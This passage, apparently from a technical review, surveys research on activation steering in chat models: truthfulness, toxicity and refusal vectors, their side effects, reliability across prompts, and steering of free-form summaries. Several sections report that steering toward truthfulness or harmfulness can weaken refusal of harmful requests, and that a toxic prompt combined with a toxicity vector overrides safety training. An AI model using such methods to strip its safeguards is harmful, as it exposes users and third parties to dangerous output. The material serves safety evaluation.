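With this protection, fine-tuning on the same commonsense questions left the AdvBench rate at 0.6% and the StrongReject rate at zero, and MC1 rose to 36.5%. When the training data also included harmful examples equal to 10% of the original data, the protected model answered 4.0% of AdvBench requests, compared with 55.2% after ordinary LoRA training. One could remove the refusal component from a steering vector in a similar way, but these experiments only covered fine-tuning.

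### Evasive answers to ordinary questions

In *IDEEA*, Wang and colleagues argue that steering for truthfulness can push chat models into a "refusal trap", where the model answers ordinary questions with "I have no comment" or a similar phrase. Such replies raise the truthfulness score but are less useful. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can be truthful in several ways, including confident answers, careful hedges and refusals, and that a single fixed direction tends to push it toward whichever one it produces most easily.

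This could be compatible with Mahmoud and colleagues' results, because the two kinds of refusal have different causes. "I have no comment" is a way to avoid saying something false, while refusing to help with a crime comes from safety training, not from uncertainty. A vector could therefore make the first kind more common and the second rarer. Joad and colleagues' finding that different categories of refusal have different directions makes this more plausible.

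But the counts in *IDEEA* show little evidence of a trap. The table gives the rates without and with ITI. I calculated the last column by subtracting refusals from uninformative answers, assuming that every refusal is uninformative.

| Model | Uninformative answers (%) | Refusals (%) | Other uninformative answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.0 / 45.1 | 36.5 / 30.6 | 0.5 / 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.8 / 27.6 | 18.7 / 0.3 | 2.1 / 27.3 |
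| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.7 / 13.2 | 13.4 / 10.1 | 0.3 / 3.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.1 / 5.8 | 4.1 / 5.6 | 0.0 / 0.2 |

Steering lowered Llama 2 7B's refusal rate from 36.5% to 31%, although Wang and colleagues write that the rate climbs and call this model the clearest case. Refusals almost disappeared on Llama 3 8B. Only Mistral refused slightly more often, and the change is well within the variation between test splits.

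ITI made the two Llama models less informative, but the additional uninformative answers weren't refusals. Some may have been true statements that didn't answer the question, like the earlier answer about Seattle's rainfall. ITI made both Gemma models more informative. For Gemma2 9B, the share of uninformative answers fell from 26.8% to 9.1%.

The tendency of truthfulness steering to increase refusals is better documented for the original LLaMA-7B, where Li and colleagues found that stronger steering produced more "no comment" replies. Newer chat models often give such replies before any steering, so steering has more room to reduce them. Other methods reduced them further on Llama 2 7B. CAA cut refusals from 36.5% to 15.4%. SEA, which edits activations by projecting them onto chosen subspaces, cut them to 7.6% and also gave the highest truthfulness score.

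In both studies, steering toward truthfulness tends to make chat models more likely to answer, which is useful for ordinary questions and dangerous for harmful requests. Wang and colleagues didn't test their truthfulness vectors on harmful requests, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't report how often their steered models declined ordinary questions, so neither study shows whether the same vector causes both changes. An easy test would be to give one steered model both sets of prompts and count its refusals on each.

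*IDEEA* also shows that the way researchers measure toxicity can tie it closely to refusal. Wang and colleagues built vectors from safe and unsafe replies and tested them on TET, the set of prompts written to provoke toxic text. Their judge counted a reply as safe only if it was coherent and either declined the request or redirected it safely. Llama 3 8B gave safe replies 74.0% of the time without steering, 79.1% with ITI and 84.7% with the better *IDEEA* variant. Amplifying a sparse autoencoder feature gave the highest rate, 91.7%.

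A vector that only made the model refuse more would score well on this test. That may be acceptable, since refusing is often a reasonable response to these prompts. But someone who uses the score to choose a toxicity vector could end up with a refusal vector, so they would also need to test for over-refusal.

### A wider test of side effects

*STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured side effects on a much larger scale. It applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and tested the steered models on 17 datasets in seven groups.

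| Group | What the tests measure |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness | How often the model gives unsafe replies to harmful requests |
| Bias | Stereotyped answers, and agreement with toxic statements from ToxiGen |
| Hallucination | Contradicting a given text, and making up facts |
| Social behaviours | Sycophancy, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits, and prolonging conversations |
| Reasoning | Multiple-choice science questions, from simple to expert level |
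| Epistemic integrity | TruthfulQA with two options, and changing the meaning of an opinion while rewording it |
| Normative judgment | Ethical dilemmas, and choices between left- and right-leaning statements |

The steering targets were more harmful replies, less hallucination and less bias. The harmful-reply experiments test how easily steering can remove a model's safeguards. The bias tests are the closest to toxicity, but they measure whether a model agrees with toxic statements, not whether it writes toxic text.

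For each experiment, they calculated two numbers. Effectiveness measures the improvement on the behaviour they were steering. Entanglement measures the typical size of the changes on all the other datasets:

Entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (y_steered − y)²]

where n is the number of other datasets, and y is the model's score on one of them before steering. Suppose there are three other datasets, and their scores change by +2, −6 and 0 points. Entanglement is √(40/3), or about 3.7 points. A simple average would give −1.3, because the improvement would cancel part of the loss.

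Squaring the changes counts improvements as entanglement just as much as losses. Random noise also adds to the total, so a small entanglement value may not reflect any real side effect.

### Which behaviours change

Steering had the largest effect on harmfulness, where DIM (based on the difference in means) and ACE (affine concept editing) worked best. These two methods adjust each activation according to how much of the concept it already contains, while the other three add a fixed vector.

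Results for hallucination were inconsistent. In Llama-3.1-8B, CAA and a method based on principal component analysis (PCA) improved accuracy on questions that test for made-up facts by 50% relative to the unsteered model. In Gemma and Qwen, no method had much effect on this kind of hallucination. For bias, even the successful interventions had an effectiveness below 20%, perhaps because the models already did well on the bias tests.

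The ratio of effectiveness to entanglement roughly measures the benefit for a given amount of disturbance. Each cell lists the ratios for Gemma, Llama and Qwen, in that order. The fifth method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), adds vectors across a series of layers.

| Method | Hallucination | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | −0.96 / 0.32 / 1.16 | 2.00 / 4.08 / 2.09 |
| CAA | 0.04 / 0.77 / 0.23 | −0.41 / 4.14 / −0.05 |
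| DIM | −0.66 / 0.31 / 0.49 | 5.22 / 5.46 / 6.76 |
| LAT | −0.31 / 0.19 / 0.89 | 7.05 / 1.40 / 8.70 |
| PCA | −0.79 / 1.71 / 0.57 | 1.77 / 2.12 / 5.18 |

A negative ratio must mean that the target behaviour got worse, because entanglement can't be negative. This happened with four of the five methods when Siu and colleagues steered Gemma against hallucination. They instead interpret a negative ratio as a sign that entanglement grew more than the target behaviour improved.

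Only two of the 15 hallucination ratios are above 1, compared with 13 of the 15 bias ratios. Reducing hallucination therefore usually disturbed other behaviours a lot relative to its benefit. Some of the bias ratios, such as LAT's 7.05 on Gemma, are high only because a small benefit came with very little disturbance.

Social behaviours and normative judgment changed most, whichever behaviour was being steered. Entanglement for the most affected group was above 10% in Llama and around 5% in the other two models, and individual social behaviours worsened by as much as 76%. Reasoning changed by less than 2% in every case.

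Reasoning scores may have stayed stable partly because of the tests used. Both reasoning tests are multiple choice, so a model can give the same answer even if steering narrows that answer's lead over the other options. The social behaviour tests instead use free-form replies scored by GPT-4o. One of the reasoning tests is also so hard that small models get few questions right even without steering, which leaves their scores little room to fall. Raj found large losses on written mathematics problems, so these results don't show that steering leaves reasoning intact.

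Several of the side effects are hard to guess in advance:

- Making models answer harmful requests usually made them more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations. It also made Llama much more biased and worse at moral judgments, but Qwen hardly changed on either.
- Making Llama and Qwen more harmful with DIM *reduced* how often they distorted an opinion while rewording it.
- Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political choices to the left and Llama's to the right.
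- Steering against bias changed how often Gemma and Qwen hallucinated.

Side effects also depend on how one builds the vector, so a side effect found for one truthfulness vector may not apply to another. Vectors built with CAA and PCA both made Llama less likely to invent facts, but they had opposite effects on a closely related behaviour. The PCA vector made Llama less likely to contradict a given text, while the CAA vector made it more likely to do so.

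Some evidence suggests that these patterns hold across model sizes. Siu and colleagues repeated the main experiment on Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. At all three sizes, LAT had the best ratio for bias, and social behaviours were the most sensitive to harmfulness steering. This supports using a small model to decide which side effects to look for in a somewhat larger one, but the largest model in the study had only 8 billion parameters.

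### What a filter and a condition can prevent

In their main experiments, Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed the model's predictions too much on Alpaca's everyday instructions, as measured by KL divergence. When they repeated the experiments without this filter, steering for harmfulness and hallucination was at least as effective, but entanglement increased in most cases and often more than doubled. A quick test on ordinary prompts can therefore prevent a lot of damage to other behaviours, even though it doesn't measure them directly.

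They also tried conditional steering, based on Lee and colleagues' method, without the KL filter. For harmfulness, it was as effective as unfiltered steering in all three models, and its entanglement was closer to that of filtered steering. For hallucination, it was generally more effective than both filtered and unfiltered steering, and it caused only slightly more entanglement than filtered steering. In one case, it cut hallucination by 54.5% on questions that came with inconsistent texts.

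Conditional steering reduces entanglement by leaving most unrelated prompts unsteered. In the earlier example, the three changes were +2, −6 and 0. If the detector triggers steering on only 10% of the prompts in those datasets, and steering has the same average effect on that 10% as it had on the full datasets, the changes shrink to +0.2, −0.6 and 0. Entanglement then falls from about 3.7 to 0.37, but the vector is still just as entangled on the prompts that trigger it.

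The benefit of conditional steering depends on how well the detector picks out the prompts that need steering. Conditional steering did badly for bias, probably because the bias questions resemble the Alpaca prompts used to set the detector's threshold, so the detector fired too often.

Conditional steering had more serious side effects in Llama-3.1-8B. When steered not to contradict a given text, the model began to answer some harmful requests, agreed with toxic statements far more often and got worse at moral judgments. The vector takes effect only when the detector fires, so the detector must have fired on many unrelated prompts.

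This is also independent evidence for the trade-off that Mahmoud and colleagues reported. They used a different kind of vector on an earlier Llama 3 model, yet both studies found that steering toward more truthful output could weaken refusal. The trade-off doesn't hold generally, however, as Siu and colleagues found that side effects varied greatly between models, and they report severe effects of this kind only for Llama.

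### Can the angle between two vectors predict side effects?

Raj tested whether vectors with high cosine similarity affect each other's target behaviours, using CAA vectors for the same seven behaviours as in the capability-budget experiments. Calculating similarity would be much quicker than testing every vector on every other behaviour.

For each pair, Raj steered with the vector for behaviour i and measured the resulting change in behaviour j:

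T(i → j) = (score on j when steering with i) − (score on j without steering)

Raj tested all 42 ordered pairs of seven behaviours at seven depths in four models, for a total of 1,176 measurements. Every measurement used a relative strength of 0.20.

The rank correlation between cosine similarity and the change was 0.29 overall and ranged from 0.21 to 0.37 across the four models. To check whether it was due to chance, Raj recalculated it for all 5,040 ways of assigning the seven behaviours' names. The true names gave the strongest correlation.

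The relationship is therefore real but weak. When Raj ignored the signs and compared only the sizes, the correlation fell to 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Cosine similarity weakly predicts whether a second behaviour will increase or decrease, but it gives almost no information about how much, so a similarity near zero doesn't mean that a vector is safe for the other behaviour.

Steering toward one behaviour can increase another even when the cosine similarity between their vectors is zero. Suppose that each activation consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and that the vectors for behaviours A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If later layers produce behaviour B in proportion to x₁ + x₂, steering with A's vector increases B as much as steering with B's own vector does.

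The vector for B left out x₁ because a difference in means captures only how the examples differ, and later layers may also respond to things that don't differ between them. Joad and colleagues' refusal directions may be a real case of this, since some were almost at right angles to each other but had similar effects on refusal rates.

Cosine similarity is the same whichever of the two vectors we steer with, so it also can't account for effects that run in only one direction. If behaviour A depends only on x₁, steering with B's vector leaves A unchanged, even though steering with A's vector changes B.

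The side effects also varied with depth. Their average size peaked at about 0.036, on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly 42% of the way through the models, and was between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. In a model with 32 layers, the peak corresponds to layer 13, which Raj chose for both refusal and hallucination in three of the four models. Steering at another layer might therefore reduce the side effects, but it would probably also weaken the intended effect.

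Truthfulness, toxicity and refusal form only six ordered pairs, so testing each one directly is manageable. Someone who has built a truthfulness vector needs two more tests, one for toxic text and one for refusals of harmful and harmless requests. Because refusal collapsed so suddenly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they should run both tests at the steering strength they intend to use, and again whenever they increase it.

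## Testing the effect on new prompts and in free-form text

Two vectors can have the same average effect and differ a lot in reliability. For example, one vector might raise a behaviour's score by 1 on every prompt, while another raises it by 2 on six prompts out of ten and lowers it by 0.5 on the other four. Both have an average effect of 1, but the second makes four answers in ten worse. Most steering results are averages, and many come from multiple-choice questions in the same format as the examples used to build the vector. They are therefore a poor guide to how a vector will affect a single reply or a new kind of request.

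### Steering one prompt at a time

In 2024, Tan and colleagues measured the effect of CAA vectors separately for each prompt. Their score is the lead of the option that matches the behaviour:

m = logit(matching option) − logit(other option)

They computed the lead, m, at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, fitted a straight line and called its slope the steerability. If the lead is −2, 1 and 4 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the steerability is 3. If the lead is 1.5, 1 and 0.5 at the same strengths, the steerability is −0.5, so the vector pushes the answer the wrong way. They call prompts with a negative steerability anti-steerable. Logits work better than probabilities here because probabilities flatten out near 1. Raising the lead from 4 to 6 moves the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998.

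Most of the 40 datasets contain 1,000 questions each, written by a language model, about a chat model's opinions, personality or goals. They include TruthfulQA, but none covers toxicity or refusal. Steerability varied widely within every dataset. Every dataset had some anti-steerable prompts, on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect, and in several datasets these were almost half of the prompts.

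A vector that had nothing to do with the behaviour would push about half of the prompts each way, so an anti-steerable share near one half doesn't mean that the vector reverses the behaviour. An anti-steerable prompt can also keep the same answer, as when its lead falls from 5 to 4.8. But a vector that fails on that many prompts is no use for controlling individual replies, even if its average effect is positive.

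The format of the answers explains part of the variation. Suppose that steering adds 1 to the lead of the matching option, but also adds 1.5 to the lead of option B. The matching option's lead then rises by 2.5 when it is B and falls by 0.5 when it is A. If the matching option is B half of the time, the average effect is still 1, even though half of the prompts are anti-steerable.

Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind even though they randomised the letters when building the vectors. Some datasets were easier to steer toward A and others toward B, and most were easier to steer toward "Yes" than "No". Correcting for a model's existing preference for one letter wouldn't help, because the bias is in how much steering changes the answer. The answer format explained much of the variation between prompts in some datasets, but most of the variation remained unexplained in others.

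Tan and colleagues repeated the search over layers for the datasets where steering worked worst. The best layer stayed the same for almost all of them, so a badly chosen layer doesn't explain the weak results.

Datasets that steered well on Llama 2 7B Chat tended to steer well on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Steerability was also highly correlated between these models and two others, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, so it is reasonable to use a small model to test whether a set of examples works at all. However, they had only one dataset for most behaviours, so a low score could mean that the behaviour is hard to steer or that the questions are poor. If a refusal vector works badly, it is therefore worth trying different examples before concluding that refusal itself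 is hard to steer.

### Changing the instructions

Real prompts also contain instructions that the researcher didn't use when building the vector. To test the effect of such instructions, Tan and colleagues added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the user's message or in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). For TruthfulQA, the sentence told the model that it always responds truthfully or that it always responds untruthfully.

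Vectors built without these sentences mostly still worked. The rank correlation between steerability with the original prompts and with the changed ones was 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen. The effect was weaker on average with the changed prompts, especially for Qwen, and a few behaviours were much less steerable than the correlation would suggest.

They also calculated each original vector's steerability on the changed prompts as a percentage of that of a vector built specifically for those prompts. For example, if the original vector has a steerability of 1.2 and the purpose-built one has 2, the result is 60%. This percentage tended to be lower when the added sentence had changed the unsteered model's behaviour more, although the relationship was weak (rank correlations of −0.26 for Llama 2 and −0.46 for Qwen). This is a problem because people usually steer a model when it isn't behaving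 as they want. For example, a truthfulness vector built from ordinary questions may be least dependable when a user has asked the model to lie.

### Why scattered examples make a weak vector

Each matched pair gives a difference between two activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), examined whether the differences can explain why some behaviours steer more reliably than others. It used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind, with 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 new prompts to test it. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test prompts, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%.

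These two invented behaviours show why agreement between the differences matters. Each has four pairs, and every difference has length 5.

| | Consistent behaviour | Scattered behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Pair 2 | (4, 3) | (0, 5) |
| Pair 3 | (4, −3) | (3, −4) |
| Pair 4 | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) |
| Steering vector | (4, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Length of the vector | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Average cosine with the vector | 0.82 | 0.28 |

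The scattered differences are as long as the consistent ones, but they mostly cancel, so their average is a third as long. Two of them, (3, −4) and (−4, 3), have a slightly negative cosine with the vector, (1, 1). If those differences are the right changes for these two prompts, adding the vector pushes both the wrong way, and a higher strength pushes them further.

Braun measured agreement as the average cosine between the differences and the steering vector. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable prompts. A related measure divides the average length of the differences by the length of the steering vector. It is at least 1, and equals 1 only if all the differences point the same way. In the example it is 1.2 for the consistent behaviour and 3.5 for the scattered one. In the real data it was near 2 for the datasets where steering worked best and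 above 4 for those where it worked worst.

When all the differences have the same length L, the two measures are equivalent. With v as the steering vector and d_i as the difference for pair i,

average cosine = (1/N) Σ (d_i · v) / (L|v|) = |v|² / (L|v|) = |v| / L

A ratio of 2 therefore corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.5, and a ratio of 4 to about 0.25. This is a fair approximation because the lengths in Braun's datasets varied little.

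A ratio of 4 is still far below what pure noise would give. If 500 differences pointed in random directions, their average would be about √500, or 22, times shorter than a typical difference. So even when steering works poorly for a behaviour, its examples can share a direction. That direction may represent something other than the behaviour, such as the answer format.

Cancellation also makes effect sizes harder to compare across behaviours, because Braun, like Tan and colleagues, multiplied the raw average by the strength α. At α = 1, the vector added for a scattered behaviour is therefore shorter than the one for a consistent behaviour. This may explain part of the smaller effect, and a higher α could fix that part. The share of anti-steerable prompts is better evidence of a real problem, because raising α lengthens the vector without changing its direction.

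Braun's other predictor is how well the steering direction separates the two kinds of example. Each activation is projected onto that direction, which turns it into a single number. The separation is then

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((var₊ + var₋)/2)

where the plus and minus signs stand for examples with and without the behaviour. Suppose the two averages are 1 and −1. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4, and a cut-off halfway between the averages would misclassify about 2% of bell-shaped data. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and the error rate is 31%. Datasets with a higher d′ steered more reliably.

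For the datasets where steering worked poorly, the two groups of activations overlapped along the steering direction, but a trained probe could still separate them along another direction. The activations therefore contained the distinction, and an accurate probe doesn't guarantee that steering with the difference in means will work.

### Can the geometry predict what will steer?

Both predictors take little extra compute because they need only the activations already recorded to build the vector. In principle, one could compare candidate datasets for toxicity or refusal and discard the scattered ones before steering the model.

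In another experiment, Braun tried to make the examples clearer by building vectors from seven types of prompt, some with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and some with five worked examples. For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Instructions made the differences agree so much more that ten pairs were enough for a stable vector in most datasets. But no prompt type steered clearly better than the others, and between 29% and 43% of test prompts still moved the wrong way.

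The prompts with instructions produced the highest agreement but not the most reliable steering, which suggests that agreement itself does not make steering reliable. Their agreement is probably high because every positive example contains the same instruction, so the differences share its effect whether or not the model represents the behaviour consistently. Agreement may therefore be useful for comparing behaviours with the same prompt format, but not for comparing formats. The test may also have favoured vectors built without instructions, because it used the same format as the simplest of the seven prompt types.

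Braun interprets the similar results as a sign that unreliability comes from how the model represents a behaviour, which better examples can't fix. That fits the data but is hard to reconcile with the advice to try other examples when a vector fails. All seven prompt types used the same underlying questions, so the experiment shows that rewording the prompts around those questions doesn't help much, but it is weaker evidence about replacing the questions themselves.

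Braun's evidence for the predictors is also limited to correlations from one model and one layer, all on multiple-choice tests. There is no known value of d′ above which a vector is safe to use. The predictors save little work on multiple-choice tests, because steering a few hundred prompts and counting the failures takes only minutes. They would save more if they could predict the effect on free-form text, which is slow to generate and grade, but Braun didn't test that.

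For most datasets, a vector from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one from 500 pairs, and with 150 pairs the similarity was above 0.95. Collecting thousands of examples of the same kind is therefore unlikely to make a weak vector effective.

### From choosing an option to writing an answer

Raj tested the same settings chosen under the 3-point capability budget on free-form answers. For each of three behaviours, the four models answered 24 prompts with the vector subtracted, without steering, and with the vector added. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each answer from 0 to 4, with the source model and condition hidden.

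| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only the sycophancy vector worked in both directions. The refusal vector reduced refusal when subtracted but did not increase it when added. The hallucination vector, the closest of the three to truthfulness, made the models hallucinate slightly more whether Raj added or subtracted it.

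The refusal result is probably specific to this vector and its strength. Arditi and colleagues' vector did increase refusal in free text, but it came from activations recorded before the reply, whereas a CAA vector comes from activations at the letter of a chosen option. Those activations may carry information about picking an option that matters less when the model writes its own answer. The capability budget also limited the steering strength, perhaps too strictly for refusal.

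General damage to the model would explain why steering in either direction made hallucination worse. A less accurate model makes more false statements, and at these strengths that may outweigh a small benefit from steering in the right direction. But the difference is only about 0.2 on a 5-point scale, and Raj didn't check the judge's scores against human ratings.

The averages also leave out some of the worst failures. Some steered answers from Llama 3.1 had not ended at the 4,096-token limit. This happened on 7 of the 24 prompts when Raj subtracted the refusal vector and on 5 of 24 when he added the hallucination vector. Raj removed these prompts from all three conditions to keep the comparison fair. That is reasonable for measuring behaviour, but anyone choosing a setting for real use should count these answers as failures.

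In one example that Raj picked for its contrast, Llama 3.1 with the refusal vector subtracted is asked how to avoid paying taxes. Its answer opens with a statement that it can't provide information on that, followed by four general tips. A test based only on the opening words would count this as a refusal.

The same hallucination vectors worked much better on new questions in the two-option format than in free-form writing. Raj applied them to 150 TruthfulQA questions, adding and subtracting the vector in each of the four models. In seven of the eight cases, the probability of the matching option moved in the intended direction, by 0.035 to 0.092. The exception was Qwen2.5, where subtracting the vector had no clear effect. The difference between the two formats is a good reason not to rely on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scores alone when the goal is a model that writes truthful answers.

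A change of topic can weaken a vector even within one format. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language-technology research and tested them on political questions, then did the reverse. The effect had the right sign in 14 of 16 cases but was clearly above zero in only nine. When a vector had a clear effect on its original topic, it typically kept 46.5% of that effect on the new one, but the results varied a lot. On Llama 3.1, subtracting the research vector reduced sycophancy by 0.264 on research questions and by 0.070 on political ones. On Mistral, it reduced sycophancy by 0.037 on research questions and slightly increased it on political ones.

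### Steering summaries

Summaries are a more practical test of free-form steering because they can be checked against a source text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries of chat messages, news articles and scientific papers. They used 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They built difference-in-means vectors for toxicity, sentiment, topic and readability, using 100 pairs of texts for each property.

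Sentiment, topic and readability responded well to steering in models of all sizes. Toxicity hardly changed until the steering strength reached about 2. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches chat models to avoid toxic text. They suggest that steering at very high strengths pushes activations so far from their normal range that the training no longer has an effect.

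Safety training is a plausible cause, but the task may matter too. A three-sentence summary of a news article leaves little room for insults, whereas nearly any article can be summarised in a gloomier tone. Steering the same model before and after its safety training would help separate the two explanations. We also can't judge from this result how well the vector would *reduce* toxicity, because the unsteered summaries contained almost none.

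Summary quality fell at different strengths for different properties. On Llama 8B, summaries steered for sentiment at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 stayed about as close to the human-written references as summaries written without steering. With the toxicity vector, quality dropped substantially at strengths above 1, before toxicity started to rise, so no strength produced toxic but otherwise normal summaries.

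Across all the models, strengths above 2 in either direction substantially damaged the text. As strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the target, such as good news for a positive summary, and then repeated words linked to the target. Invented facts were more common with sentiment than with readability, probably because changing the tone of a text often requires changing its content. Toxicity steering often ended in loops of toxic keywords, which would count as a success if measured by a toxicity classifier. Larger models stayed coherent at strengths that broke smaller ones.

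The invented facts make the text less truthful while it is still fluent, so a fluency test wouldn't detect them. Anyone who steers the tone of summaries should also check the summaries' claims against the source.

### Steering compared with prompting

Braun and colleagues also compared steering with prompts that encouraged or discouraged each property. The table shows average scores for Llama 1B on news articles. A lower readability score means simpler language, which positive steering is meant to produce.

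| Property | Steering, −2 | Steering, −1 | Prompt against | Neutral prompt | Prompt for | Steering, 1 | Steering, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Readability | 6.69 | 6.52 | 7.19 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

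At a strength of 1, steering and prompting had similar effects. At 2, steering had much more influence on topic and sentiment, but quality started to suffer. Prompting did almost no harm to quality. It was also better at making the language more complex, and had about the same effect as steering on simplicity.

This comparison favors steering, because a 1-billion-parameter model is not very good at following instructions. Both methods worked better on larger models, but prompting improved more, and the two ended up about equal. The Olmo-1B experiments, in which ITI mostly reduced toxicity more than prompting did, also used a very small model. We should therefore expect steering to have a smaller advantage, if any, on the much larger models most people use.

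Combining steering with a matching prompt worked best. On Gemma 12B, the combination moved the average sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction at a steering strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. If damage grows with the square of the strength, as the formula for small strengths predicts, a third of the strength would cause about a ninth of the damage.

Combining a prompt with a steering vector also overcame the models' resistance to toxicity. On Llama 3B, toxicity rose strongly at moderate steering strengths only when the prompt also requested toxic text, and the summaries didn't break down completely. So a model that resists a toxic prompt and a toxicity vector separately may still produce toxic text when they are combined, and a safety test that tries them separately would miss this.

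To make text less toxic or more truthful, it is natural to write the best prompt first, then add a vector at low strength if the prompt isn't enough. The strength has to be chosen with the prompt in place, since the prompt and the vector change the same behaviour. There is less evidence for this order in tasks other than summarization.

### New tasks and several vectors at once

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested a much wider range of properties. They built vectors for 36 writing preferences, from a formal tone to rhyming, on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each vector, they had the model answer general questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, with and without the style, and averaged the activations over all the reply tokens. They chose the layer and strength that expressed the style most while keeping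 a coherence score of at least 75 out of 100.

Results varied a lot by style, even on the same kind of questions used to build the vectors. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capital letters for emphasis, and formal or informal tone were among the ten best styles on both models. Rhyme, screenplay format, conditional expressions and third-person perspective were among the ten worst on both. When steering failed, Qwen's output was more often incoherent, while Llama's more often lacked the intended style.

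Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles that models often use anyway and that affect the whole text. Adding the same vector at every token suits a formal tone, which applies to every sentence, better than it suits rhyme, which depends mainly on the last word of each line. On this view, toxicity and general caution should be easier to steer than truthfulness, because a single wrong name or number can make an otherwise accurate answer false. None of the 36 preferences is a direct test of this.

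The vectors were then used to steer 125 summaries and 100 emails. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries. Headings and second-person narration transferred badly on both models, but the tweet style, one of the weakest on the original questions, became much stronger. A vector that seems ineffective on short questions may therefore work elsewhere, so it is worth testing on the intended task before discarding it.

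Part of the drop may come from the measurements. Subbiah and colleagues scored the original answers from 0 to 100 with one judge and the summaries and emails from −2 to 2 with another, so a style could seem weaker only because the second judge was stricter. They also chose the layer and strength by testing each combination on only five questions. The best-scoring combination probably did well partly by luck, so we expect it to do somewhat worse on any new test.

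A writer usually wants several styles at once, just as a developer might want a model to be more truthful and less toxic. Subbiah and colleagues combined up to four vectors in four ways:

- Remove the overlap between the vectors, multiply each by its own strength, and add them.
- Apply each vector at a different layer.
- Multiply each vector by its own strength and take the average.
- Scale all the vectors to length 1, take the average, and multiply it by a single strength.

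With every method, adding more vectors weakened each style. Methods that produced stronger styles tended to produce less coherent text, and the vectors' strengths had to be retuned for each combination.

Geometry shows why this trade-off is hard to avoid. Suppose four vectors are at right angles to each other and each has a relative strength of 0.2. Adding them keeps each at full strength, but the combined push has a relative strength of 0.2 × √4 = 0.4, twice that of a single vector. Averaging them reduces the combined push to 0.1, but also reduces each vector's strength to 0.05. Vectors that are not at right angles also interfere with each other. If the truthfulness vector is (1, 0) and the refusal vector is (−0.6, 0.8), their sum is (0.4, 0.8), so refusal steering cancels 60% of the push toward truthfulness.

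Removing the overlap from the refusal vector leaves (0, 0.8), which no longer interferes with truthfulness but may be less effective at producing refusals. Applying the vectors at different layers doesn't avoid the interference, because later layers receive the effects of all earlier steering. Two vectors that each keep capability loss within a set limit can therefore exceed that limit when combined, so their strengths have to be tuned and tested together.
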